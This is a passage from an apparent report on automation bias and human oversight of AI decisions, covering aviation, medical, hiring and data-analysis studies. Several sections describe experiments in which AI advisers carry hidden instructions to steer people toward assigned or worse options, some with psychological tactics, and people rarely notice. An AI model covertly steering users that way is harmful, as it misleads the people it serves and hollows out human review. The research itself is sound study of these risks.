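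The role of competing tasks is also in dispute. A 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as reading scans or interpreting heart traces. This finding is relevant to the officers because reviewing is their only task. Saying that their 100 files a day compete with one another for attention would stretch the original idea of a competing task.

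The engineer and psychologist Neville Moray raised the more basic objection that it makes sense to look rarely at a display that rarely changes. He thought researchers should call people complacent only if they look less often than an ideal observer would, and missing a failure doesn't prove that they did. An officer who opened every attachment in every file would have no time left for the hard cases. An inspector would need to know how often the model errs and how long each check takes to show that the officer is complacent, and most experiments don't work this out.

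### An aid that helps and harms

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether people make more mistakes with an automated aid than without one. Eighty students kept a simulated aircraft on course with a joystick, reported when it passed marked points on a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

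In *Automation*, the final report to NASA on this research, Skitka reports that across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave six wrong instructions. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

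The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated how often it announced events, putting the figure at about 81% when it was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring tended to make more errors of both kinds, while those who thought it erred often tended to make fewer.

The students with the aid did better overall in the study, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nevertheless presented the study as a warning about modern cockpits. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, its users responded correctly to 83 and the other students to 72. On the 12 that it got wrong, its users responded correctly to about six and the other students to nearly all.

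The aid added about 0.13 correct responses per event that it handled properly and took away about 0.52 per event that it got wrong. If people used it in the same way whatever its reliability, it would do net harm once it was wrong on more than about 20% of events. The 1993 experiment shows that this is a large assumption, but the calculation explains how an aid can cause striking errors and still be worth having.

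A later study in medicine found larger effects. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, presented as an AI's, and in 12 of 40 cases the researchers had deliberately made it wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced readers in the study gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right and in 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

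The drop is large, but it is the difference between readers' performance with correct suggestions and with wrong ones, not between reading with AI and without it. Part of the drop is the loss of the help that correct suggestions gave, and only the rest is harm from wrong ones. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, and a hospital would be unlikely to buy a product with that error rate.

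### Not looking, and looking but deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into two types by how a person treats contrary evidence. A person with *weak* automation bias doesn't consult the evidence, while one with *strong* automation bias considers it but still follows the system. Strong automation bias doesn't necessarily have worse consequences. The warehouse worker loses the same money whether the officer never opened his payslip or read it, concluded that he still qualified, and approved the recommendation anyway because the model is usually right.

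They illustrate weak bias with an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated computer system. In simple cases, wrong advice from the system raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with having no advice, partly because the students checked less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

Their main example of strong bias comes from a study by Emely Rosbach and colleagues. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's, which improved the result 29 times and worsened it 38 times. Time pressure did not make them do this more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

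Jovchevski and colleagues treat weak bias as a form of negligence. The officer who leaves the payslip unopened intends no harm, but she should have known better, because she had access to the evidence and her role required her to use it. They apply this only when someone with the expertise for the role could, with reasonable effort, recognise the evidence as contradictory. If the payslip is in an archive that takes ten minutes to search and the officer has 3.6 minutes, they wouldn't call her error automation bias. The negligence, if there is any, lies with whoever set the workload. On the account by Sterz and colleagues, an officer who has the payslip on her screen but can no longer concentrate by case 94 would also have an excuse.

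An officer who reads the payslip and defers to the system anyway isn't negligent in this sense, because she did look. Jovchevski and colleagues call this *epistemic deference*, which means treating another's judgment as more credible than one's own simply because of where it comes from. They object mainly because she could justify her decision to the warehouse worker only by citing the system's record, not the facts of his case: "I saw evidence that you qualified, but the system is usually right." If the agency keeps a person in the process to weigh the reasons in each case, she hasn't done that. They consider her error morally more troubling than the same error by a fully automated system.

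The pathologists may have deferred rationally, because they doubted their own estimates and had good reason to think that the AI counts cells better. But Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, however confident the user is. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't sure. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with irregular incomes, but follows the system because it generally predicts well. If the applicant would have repaid the loan, Jovchevski and colleagues argue, the decision was biased even though the officer doubted their own judgment.

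The loan officer seems to be at fault because he knew of a specific weakness in the system that applied to this applicant, whereas the pathologists knew of none. Counting their 38 harmful changes as bias and their 29 helpful ones as good consultation judges them by the outcome, even though a pathologist may have reasoned the same way both times. The argument is more convincing for people who keep deferring to a system while it repeatedly makes errors in front of them. Jovchevski and colleagues also accept that deference can be rational, particularly when a system far outperforms people at a task they can't check.

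A 2024 experiment by Artur Klingbeil and colleagues provides better evidence that people set their own judgment aside. Participants saw another player's record, judged how likely that player was to cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Of those who thought the other player very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did after receiving advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

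That result suggests that people defer to machines in particular. An older medical experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues suggests otherwise, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*. Humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate regardless of the label. At least some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice from any source.

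Reviewers sometimes defer to tools they don't trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because doing so lowered the professional risk of their decisions. Similarly, an officer may doubt a model but approve its recommendation because an override requires a written report. Teaching her about automation bias would do little good, since she already doubts the model.

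### Checking the output of current AI systems

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that resembles the officers' job. The 2,784 participants saw tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions and checked figures that an AI had extracted from them, accepting each figure or flagging it as wrong. In the first three tables, the AI's figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Some participants also had to correct any figure they flagged, and some could earn a bonus for high accuracy.

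Having to type the correction made people flag fewer figures and accept more wrong ones. Neither the bonus nor the AI's early performance made a meaningful difference. For the benefits agency, this suggests that it matters whether approving or overriding requires the extra typing. Making an officer type in the monthly income before she can approve adds work to approving, while making her type it in before she can override makes it easier to agree with the model. In the second case, the agency will record fewer overrides even if its model has not improved.

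The strongest predictor of performance was the participants' attitude to AI, which some of them had reported in a survey a week earlier. Sceptics detected errors more reliably and were more accurate, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. The researchers measured these attitudes rather than assigning them, so sceptics may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they do any task. An agency therefore couldn't assume that making its staff more suspicious would make them better reviewers.

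*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had already taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from a language model, which the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, identifies as ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received advice without deliberate errors, while the other half received advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

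The errors in the advice lowered these physicians' scores even though they had the training and could have ignored the advice. As with the mammograms, though, the trial compared good advice with bad. It had no group without AI and no group without the training, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone or how much worse untrained colleagues would have done.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, October 2026) reports what people do when an AI agent produces the whole piece of work. The researchers watched 20 professionals at a large technology company, including designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, think aloud as they worked with an agent. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data contained no record of who had left, as the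 instructions stated, so participants had to construct a substitute.

When left to itself, the agent built the substitute label from the same variables it then used to make predictions. The model was in effect predicting its own inputs, a flaw data scientists call *label leakage*, so it scored above 90% but could not help the user predict who would leave. Of the fifteen participants who produced a model, eleven had this flaw in theirs, and none of them noticed it.

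Some participants had read a good deal. One said she didn't understand the output and couldn't pick out any problems, but would keep reading. Another tried to go through the work line by line. Both ended with low validity scores. Two others asked the agents to check the work, but the checks didn't reveal the leak. In a separate exercise without AI, more than half of the participants caught most errors that were visible in a document's wording, such as an inappropriate rule for excluding people from the analysis. Nobody caught a passage that discussed what a negative correlation would mean when the reported correlation was practically zero, because that required comparing the passage with the number.

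Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses because they studied a small group doing a single task under a tight time limit. The participants were also steering an agent, which is a broader job than approving a recommendation. But the error that nobody caught is the kind that the officer reviewing the warehouse worker's case has to catch. Every document looks complete, and the problem appears only when she compares the model's stated reason with the payslip.

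### Expertise and training

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect both novices and experts, so hiring better reviewers or training existing ones may not be enough to prevent them. In the mammography study, when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong in over half of those cases. In a 1998 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than less experienced ones.

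Expertise may protect unreliably because it helps people find errors when they examine the work but doesn't ensure that they examine it. In a study by Ma and colleagues, experts understood what they had produced better than novices did, with average scores of 51% and 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of the three handed the work to several agents, didn't look at the steps in between, and ran out of time before he could review the result. Four of the eleven people who missed the label leakage were also experts. The only two participants who noticed or explicitly avoided it were both data scientists.

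People are also poor judges of how closely they supervise. Before the task, the participants rated how much control they normally keep when working with AI, and observers later rated how much they kept during the task. Seven of the twelve novices had claimed more control than they exercised, and none had claimed less. The unfamiliar task may explain part of the difference, but an agency that asks its officers how carefully they review should expect them to overstate their care.

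Training seems to work best when it is specific. In a second experiment in her NASA report, Skitka had students fly the simulator alone or in pairs after one of three kinds of training. Students told that they *could* verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions. Those told that they *must* verify them followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Those taught about omission and commission errors, and how to prevent them, followed 2.59. None of the training reduced omission errors. Neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" next to each instruction affected either kind of error.

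Explaining automation bias to students cut their commission errors by about a third immediately afterward, but did not help them catch events that the aid failed to announce. The European AI Act, which mentions automation bias by name, relies partly on this kind of awareness. The physicians in Pakistan had much longer training and still became less accurate when given bad advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues have since turned to prompts at the moment of decision, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

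### Rejecting good advice

People also rely on automation too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Victor Riley called this *disuse*, and called over-reliance *misuse*. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues studied disuse under the newer name *algorithm aversion*. They showed that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often avoided it afterwards, even when it predicted better than they did. People were quicker to give up on the algorithm than on a human who made the same mistake.

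The two tendencies are compatible, because trust changes with experience. Jovchevski and colleagues describe experiments by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which most participants at first expected an automated aid to outperform a human one by a wide margin. Seeing the aid's errors can lower trust, but an explanation of why the aid might err raised it again, even among people who knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, by contrast, three early tables full of errors made no meaningful difference. Whether seeing a mistake lowers trust evidently depends on the task, and researchers can't yet predict it well.

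Algorithm aversion exposes a weakness in any study that reports only how many wrong suggestions people accept. A reviewer who rejected every suggestion would catch every error but be useless. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people's use of AI, argues that tests must measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. By that standard, the unaided students in Skitka's experiment did worse than the aided ones across all 100 events, although they did far better on 12 of them.

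In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) provide the broadest evidence on both sides. They had AI agents collect and combine the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53). But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). People gained most from AI when it outperformed them.

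If the AI alone does better than both the person and the two together, people must be rejecting some good advice or adding mistakes of their own, and more deference would have improved the results. If the person alone does best, the loss may come from following bad advice. The average combines very different tasks, so it is a poor guide to any single workplace, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. Still, it shows that adding a human check does not always make decisions more accurate.

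### When deference lowers total errors

Suppose that a share *w* of the model's recommendations is wrong. An officer who examines every file catches a share *c* of the wrong recommendations, but also rejects a share *f* of the sound ones by mistake. Compared with approving everything, her review removes *wc* errors per file and adds *(1 − w)f*. It lowers the total only if

wc > (1 − w)f.

The officer from the previous section rejects 80% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the sound ones. She corrects as many errors as she introduces when the model is wrong in one case out of nine, or about 11%. If the model is wrong more often than that, her reviews reduce the total number of errors. With a crude model that is wrong in 2,000 of 10,000 cases, approving everything leaves 2,000 errors. If all five officers review as she does, they miss 400 of the wrong recommendations and reject 800 sound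 ones, for a total of 1,200 errors.

The agency's actual model is wrong in only 100 of 10,000 cases, and the result is reversed. The officers now catch 80 errors and create 990, because there are so many more sound recommendations to reject by mistake. But the model's errors needn't be spread evenly. Suppose that 150 of the month's files contain a lump sum, and that the model is wrong in 60 of them. If the officers use their own judgment on these files and approve the rest, they do better than with either extreme:

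| What the officers do | Payments wrongly stopped | Payments wrongly continued | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Judge every file themselves | 20 | 990 | 1,010 |
| Judge only the files with lump sums | 52 | 9 | 61 |

A simple total treats all errors as equally bad. But the warehouse worker may miss his rent if the agency stops his payment, whereas the agency can often recover an overpayment later. Judging every file saves 80 people from losing money they are entitled to, but lets 990 payments continue by mistake. That is worthwhile if a wrongful stop is more than about 12 times as bad as a wrongful continuation. An officer who overrides the model too often when all errors count equally could therefore be doing what the agency should want.

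The officer who judges only the lump-sum files defers to the model in the other 9,850 of 10,000 cases, and 40 people still lose their payments without anyone having questioned the model. But she avoids the loan officer's mistake, because she stops deferring where she knows the model is weak. She can learn that it misreads lump sums only if somebody tells her how earlier cases turned out.

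## Dependence on the options that the system presents

An officer at the benefits agency can learn that the model misreads lump sums because each recipient either qualified or didn't, and somebody can tell her which afterwards. Many decisions that people now make with AI have no single right answer that anyone can check. A manager who hires one of two good candidates never finds out how the other would have done, and an economist may know several respectable ways to measure the same effect. In such decisions, a reviewer can read and understand everything, make no mistake, and still choose whatever the system favoured.

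*Option dependence* is a working label for cases where the options a system shows or favours determine the reviewer's choice, even when none of them is wrong. The test is whether she would have chosen differently if the system had favoured another option. Automation bias requires evidence against the system's cue, but option dependence can occur when the evidence supports both options equally well.

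### One shortlist, four routes

Suppose a bus company needs someone to run its largest depot, and 180 people apply. Software ranks them and sends five applications to the operations director, who can interview two. Two of the five stand out: a depot manager from a rival company and an army logistics officer. Either would do the job well. The director spends an afternoon reading all five applications in full. The software could still determine her choice in four ways.

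One is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer a person sees. The screen shows a "fit score" of 84 for the depot manager and 76 for the officer. After reading both applications, the director gives them 82 and 78. She has adjusted the software's scores instead of working out her own, and if the software had swapped them, she might well have preferred the officer. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in 1974. In their best-known demonstration, volunteers watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, numbers unrelated to the question that followed, and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65.

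Professionals are also swayed by the figures they are shown. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price affected their valuations as much as it affected those of undergraduates. The students admitted this influence, while the agents largely denied it.

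A *default* is what happens if nobody changes anything. The software has already ticked the depot manager and a rail planner for interview. The director may move the ticks, but she thinks the officer is about as good as the planner, so she has little reason to swap them. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they had to opt out, 82% stayed in, and when they had to choose without a default, 79% agreed.

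The software can also supply a *persuasive rationale*. It writes that the depot manager has run a site with 90 drivers and could start without training. The director checks this against the application and finds it accurate. The software could have written, just as accurately, that the officer has reorganised a larger fleet and would question routines that a depot manager takes for granted. Because it didn't, the director won't find this argument for the officer by checking the rationale for errors.

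Finally, the *list may leave out the best option*. The strongest applicant has spent ten years scheduling crews and vessels for a ferry company, but the software ranked her 23rd because her application never mentions buses. The woman at the benefits agency whose hours had been cut was hidden from the officers in the same way. The director, however, has five real people to compare and can easily forget the other 175 applicants.

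To find out which of these influenced the director, the company would have to change one thing at a time. It could swap the scores, move a tick, ask for the missing paragraph or pull a few applications from below the cut. In practice, these influences tend to occur together. If an AI assistant writes "I'd interview the depot manager, because she has run a site of this size", that sentence gives the director a first answer, makes it easy to accept, supplies a reason for it and draws attention away from the other applicants.

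### The coin-flip trial

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of this combined influence on professionals. All three work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and they tested the company's own agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) explains that people usually assume an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter.

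Fifty analysts took part, all practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention changed. They spent about an hour evaluating an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The board wanted to know whether to roll the service out to all member farms or discontinue it. It required the service to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%, but didn't define productivity. The analysts therefore had to make four choices, each with two defensible options, before making a recommendation.

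For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to raise the choice when the work reached it and to make the strongest case that the data allowed. It was not to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), gives the results for each choice:

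| Choice | Options | Analysts who went with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally, or large producers count for more | 90% |
| Method | Compare how farms changed before and after joining, or compare farms directly and adjust for their differences | 82% |
| Coverage | Only the farms that joined, or the whole membership | 81% |

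Overall, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The trial's main measure is the share who chose option A when the agent favoured A, minus the share who chose A when it favoured B. This difference was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). If no analyst chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices. The analysts would have made the other 28% the same way regardless, and half of those matched the agent's side by chance, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of the 86%.

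Inattention doesn't fully explain this dependence. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before turning to the agent. The agent wrote the code for the plan, then argued for a different option on two of the choices, and the analyst accepted its recommendations. In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. Analysts switched in 60% of the cases where the agent then disagreed, compared with 6% of those where it agreed.

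Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a side in 77% of the choices. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

Expertise did not reliably help either. IT之家's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026) reports that research experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI made no dependable difference. Ma and colleagues found that experts more often broke a task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, though they finished less of the task. The two results are compatible because expertise helps people find a flaw such as label leakage, but an analyst who scrutinises yield per hectare will find nothing wrong with it.

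After the task, the analysts explained each choice without access to their conversation with the agent. In their explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, while 15% mentioned the agent at least once. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that the agent's views had been assigned. Average confidence in the result, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 71 among analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices and 73 among those who had departed from it at least once.

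The economist Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind, compared this to subliminal manipulation. That comparison goes too far, because the agent made its arguments openly and the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. The questionnaire asked why they preferred one option to the other, and most people wouldn't answer that by naming the colleague who convinced them either. Someone who accepts a good argument may fairly call the conclusion her own. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they just went along with it.

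#### The final recommendation

The coin flip had a weaker direct effect on the recommendation. When the agent favoured a rollout, 54% of analysts recommended one, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing the service. In the registered analysis, the effect was 17 percentage points and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent's side also appeared to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that their own estimate contradicted, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.110). Each analyst made only one recommendation, so the trial had a quarter as much data on recommendations as on analytical choices.

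There was also less left to decide by that stage. Each of the four choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, which could affect whether it fell above or below the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

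#### How far to trust the trial

Eleven more analysts chose to work without the agent. Six of them made errors serious enough to invalidate their results, compared with three of the 50 who used it, and their median time was 90 minutes instead of 65. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, but analysts who decline such a tool may differ in skill or habits from those who use it. Still, the comparison is a problem for proposals to protect independent judgment by taking the agent away, because independent conclusions based on broken code don't give the board a useful second opinion.

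The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so registration can't entirely rule out that they fitted the analysis to results they had already seen. An effect of 72 points would probably remain under most reasonable changes of method. The 82% figure deserves more caution because it wasn't part of the registered plan.

The result may also not hold in other settings, because the trial used one task with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The most important limit is that the researchers instructed the agent to argue for one side. A typical user's agent has no such instruction and may argue less hard, but it is unlikely to be neutral. When the researchers ran their agent without assigning it a side, it picked the same five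 options in 91% of runs.

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest making the decision points visible while the work is under way and having experts state their own assumptions. An agent could also present the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. They add that organisations should decide which choices need a person's own judgment and set aside time for them. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, would put some of this into the agent's standing instructions. Before signing an analysis, he also wants to know how its conclusion would change under the alternatives. That check is the best of these ideas for revealing dependence on the options presented, because an analyst who reruns the numbers with yield per unit of cost can see whether the recommendation changes.

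### A written rationale beside the recommendation

The agent in the coin-flip trial always argued for its side, so the trial can't separate the effect of its arguments from that of its preference. Researchers from Harvard Business School and other universities tested the two separately. They worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social innovations, on 48 entries to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes the 228 evaluators as 72 experts and 156 non-expert community screeners.

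Lane and Boussioux (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, compared three groups of evaluators screening proposals. One group worked without AI, another saw a recommendation from GPT-4, a language model, to pass or fail each proposal, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions, about 13 each. Lane and Boussioux report that the rationales made evaluators rely more on the AI and did not strengthen their own judgment. They link this to the mental load of screening many proposals quickly.

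A hurried evaluator who is given a rationale can answer an easier question. She can ask whether the paragraph about a proposal for a rural clinic sounds sensible instead of working out whether the proposal would succeed. A bus company's director does much the same when she checks that a depot manager really did run a site with 90 drivers.

The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with four experts. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the rationales made recommendations more persuasive without making the evaluators' decisions more accurate. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* adds that the AI led evaluators to reject promising entries that the experts would have kept. But early-stage innovations have no track record against which to check the experts' verdicts, so some of the supposed mistakes may have been reasonable differences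 of opinion.

The effect of the rationale is also less settled than these headlines imply. An earlier draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), looked at AI recommendations to fail an entry on subjective grounds. Evaluators who engaged more deeply with these recommendations agreed with the AI more, particularly when it gave no rationale. The two versions therefore stress different conditions, but the earlier finding suggests that closer attention does not by itself make evaluators more independent of the AI.

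### Advisers with a hidden aim

Claude Code had no stake in yield per hectare, but some of the AI advisers in an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had an aim of their own. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the experiment in September 2026. An earlier version, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), describes the three advisers. One worked for the user's benefit, another had hidden instructions to steer the user towards a worse option, and the third had the same instructions plus a set of established psychological tactics.

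The 233 participants rated the options in everyday decisions before and after talking to one adviser. Some decisions were financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and others were emotional, such as handling a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, and the researchers designed one to be the best. The inferior products included one that locked the buyer into a subscription, and the inferior ways to cope included avoidance and self-blame.

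Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that misaligned AI advisers multiplied participants' odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight. The shift reached 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called the two misaligned advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the honest adviser. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 86.5% and 75.6%, compared with 87.2% for the honest adviser.

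Here the options did differ in quality, so participants who followed an adviser that worked against them made worse choices. All four options stayed in view throughout, so these advisers succeeded without hiding the best one. For emotional decisions, participants rated the adviser that worked against them without special tactics almost as helpful as the honest one. They were consumers with no duty to check anybody's work, and a professional reviewer might be warier. Even so, their ratings suggest that a company may not find out whether an AI system serves its staff well by surveying them.

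Telling people about the adviser's interest may not solve this. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of best choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbots' influence was just as strong when the researchers presented them as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with a financial incentive also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less.

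### What deference costs when both options are good

The bus company may have no reason to mind if its director always interviews the candidate whom the software favours. Both candidates would do the job well, so deferring loses no accuracy and saves her an afternoon. Sterz and colleagues hold that oversight exists to avert risks, and neither candidate poses one. People also often adopt the views of persuasive colleagues without anyone calling it a failure.

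This argument holds for a single decision with a harmless preference. In the coin-flip trial, chance made the agent's preferences harmless on average, but a real system's preferences come from its training or its maker's instructions and tend to favour the same side every time. Suppose the firm that sells the shortlisting software also runs a recruitment agency, and it sets the software to favour the agency's candidates whenever two applicants are close. Every candidate on the list would be qualified, so the director would find nothing to correct, and her review would give the company almost no protection. As Cornelißen points out, a review that looks only for errors can't detect this kind of influence.

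The company also loses independent checks. Suppose the farming cooperative hires two analysts to check each other's work. If they chose at random between two options on each of four choices, they would agree on all four one time in 16, or about 6%. If both work with agents that favour the same options, and each goes along 86% of the time, they agree on a given choice with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or about 0.76, and on all four about 33% of the time. The board would take their agreement as confirmation, although much of it comes from the agents favouring the same options. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this false consensus, which could also weaken the independence of AI safety reviews.

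A second AI system isn't an obvious substitute for an independent person. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports another experiment, in which AI agents reacted much more strongly than people to small changes in how a choice was presented. An AI reviewer that receives the shortlist with the scores and ticks already filled in might depend on them even more than the director does.

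*Diversity across reviewers* disappears in a similar way. Suppose 40 bus companies each choose between a depot manager and an army officer. If their directors are evenly divided, about 20 officers get jobs. If all the companies use software that favours depot managers and follow it 86% of the time, only about six do. No company has made a bad hire, but the industry learns much less about how officers perform. Officers are also more likely to be rejected everywhere. One who has an even chance at each of ten companies has about one chance in 1,000 of being turned down by all ten, but this rises to 22% when the companies share the software.

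These calculations assume that people would differ from one another without the system, but sometimes they wouldn't. Directors who all came up through depots may favour depot managers more consistently than any software would. Agents don't always converge either. On a question about immigration and social policy, repeated runs of coding agents have produced at least as much variety in methods as human research teams. An agent that argued for the army officer could broaden a director's view, but the danger is that many reviewers will get the same argument from the same system.

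Whether this is a failure of oversight depends on why the company involves the director. She has succeeded if her job is to keep out unqualified people, because all five candidates are qualified. But if her job is to apply the company's own priorities, or to guard against a supplier whose interests differ from the company's, she has failed even though she paid attention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition captures this failure better than an error count does, because a choice that flips whenever the software's preference flips isn't responding to the company's reasons.

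The last loss is *knowledge of who decided*. Suppose the rejected officer asks why he didn't get an interview, and the director sincerely tells him that the company wanted someone who could start without training. But that sentence came from the software, and the company had never decided that a quick start mattered more than fresh ideas. If the board later wants to change that priority, it won't know to change the software's settings, because the file contains only a reasoned decision with the director's signature. The loan officer who deferred to a risk score could at least have named the score as his reason. The director's written reasons are relevant, accurate and sincere, and they would read the same if she had thought of them herself.

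## What can show that a reviewer paid attention

An inspector can't observe attention directly, so he has to infer it from traces. A trace helps him only if an attentive officer would probably have left a different one than an inattentive officer. He can't tell from the operations director's reasons who thought of them, or from the benefits agency's logs who read the files.

Statisticians express this as a *likelihood ratio*: the probability of the trace if the officer examined the file, divided by its probability if she didn't. Suppose an officer who examines a file never rejects a sound recommendation and catches 80% of the wrong ones, while an officer who doesn't examine it always approves. When the recommendation is sound, both approve, so the ratio is 1 and the inspector learns nothing. When it is wrong, the first officer approves it 20% of the time and the second always does. One missed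 error is therefore five times as likely if the officer didn't examine the file, and three in a row are 125 times as likely if she examined none of the files than if she examined them all. But only one recommendation in 100 is wrong, and the inspector doesn't know which.

He could draw on eight kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can refute | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Approval log | That the officer handled the case, if her account has no entry for it | That someone using her account approved it |
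| Time on the case | That she read the file, if the time was too short | That she had time to read it |
| Opened documents | That she saw evidence in a document she never opened | That the document reached her screen |
| Eye tracking | That she read a line her gaze never reached | That she looked at the line |
| Override rate | That she catches most errors, once the inspector knows how many there are | How often she disagrees with the model |
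| Written reasons | That she understood the case, if her reason contradicts the file | That whoever composed the reason had the facts in it |
| Seeded cases | That she usually catches errors of the kind planted | How often she catches them |
| Re-review of a sample | That nearly all the decisions are right | How often they are wrong |

### Logs and clocks

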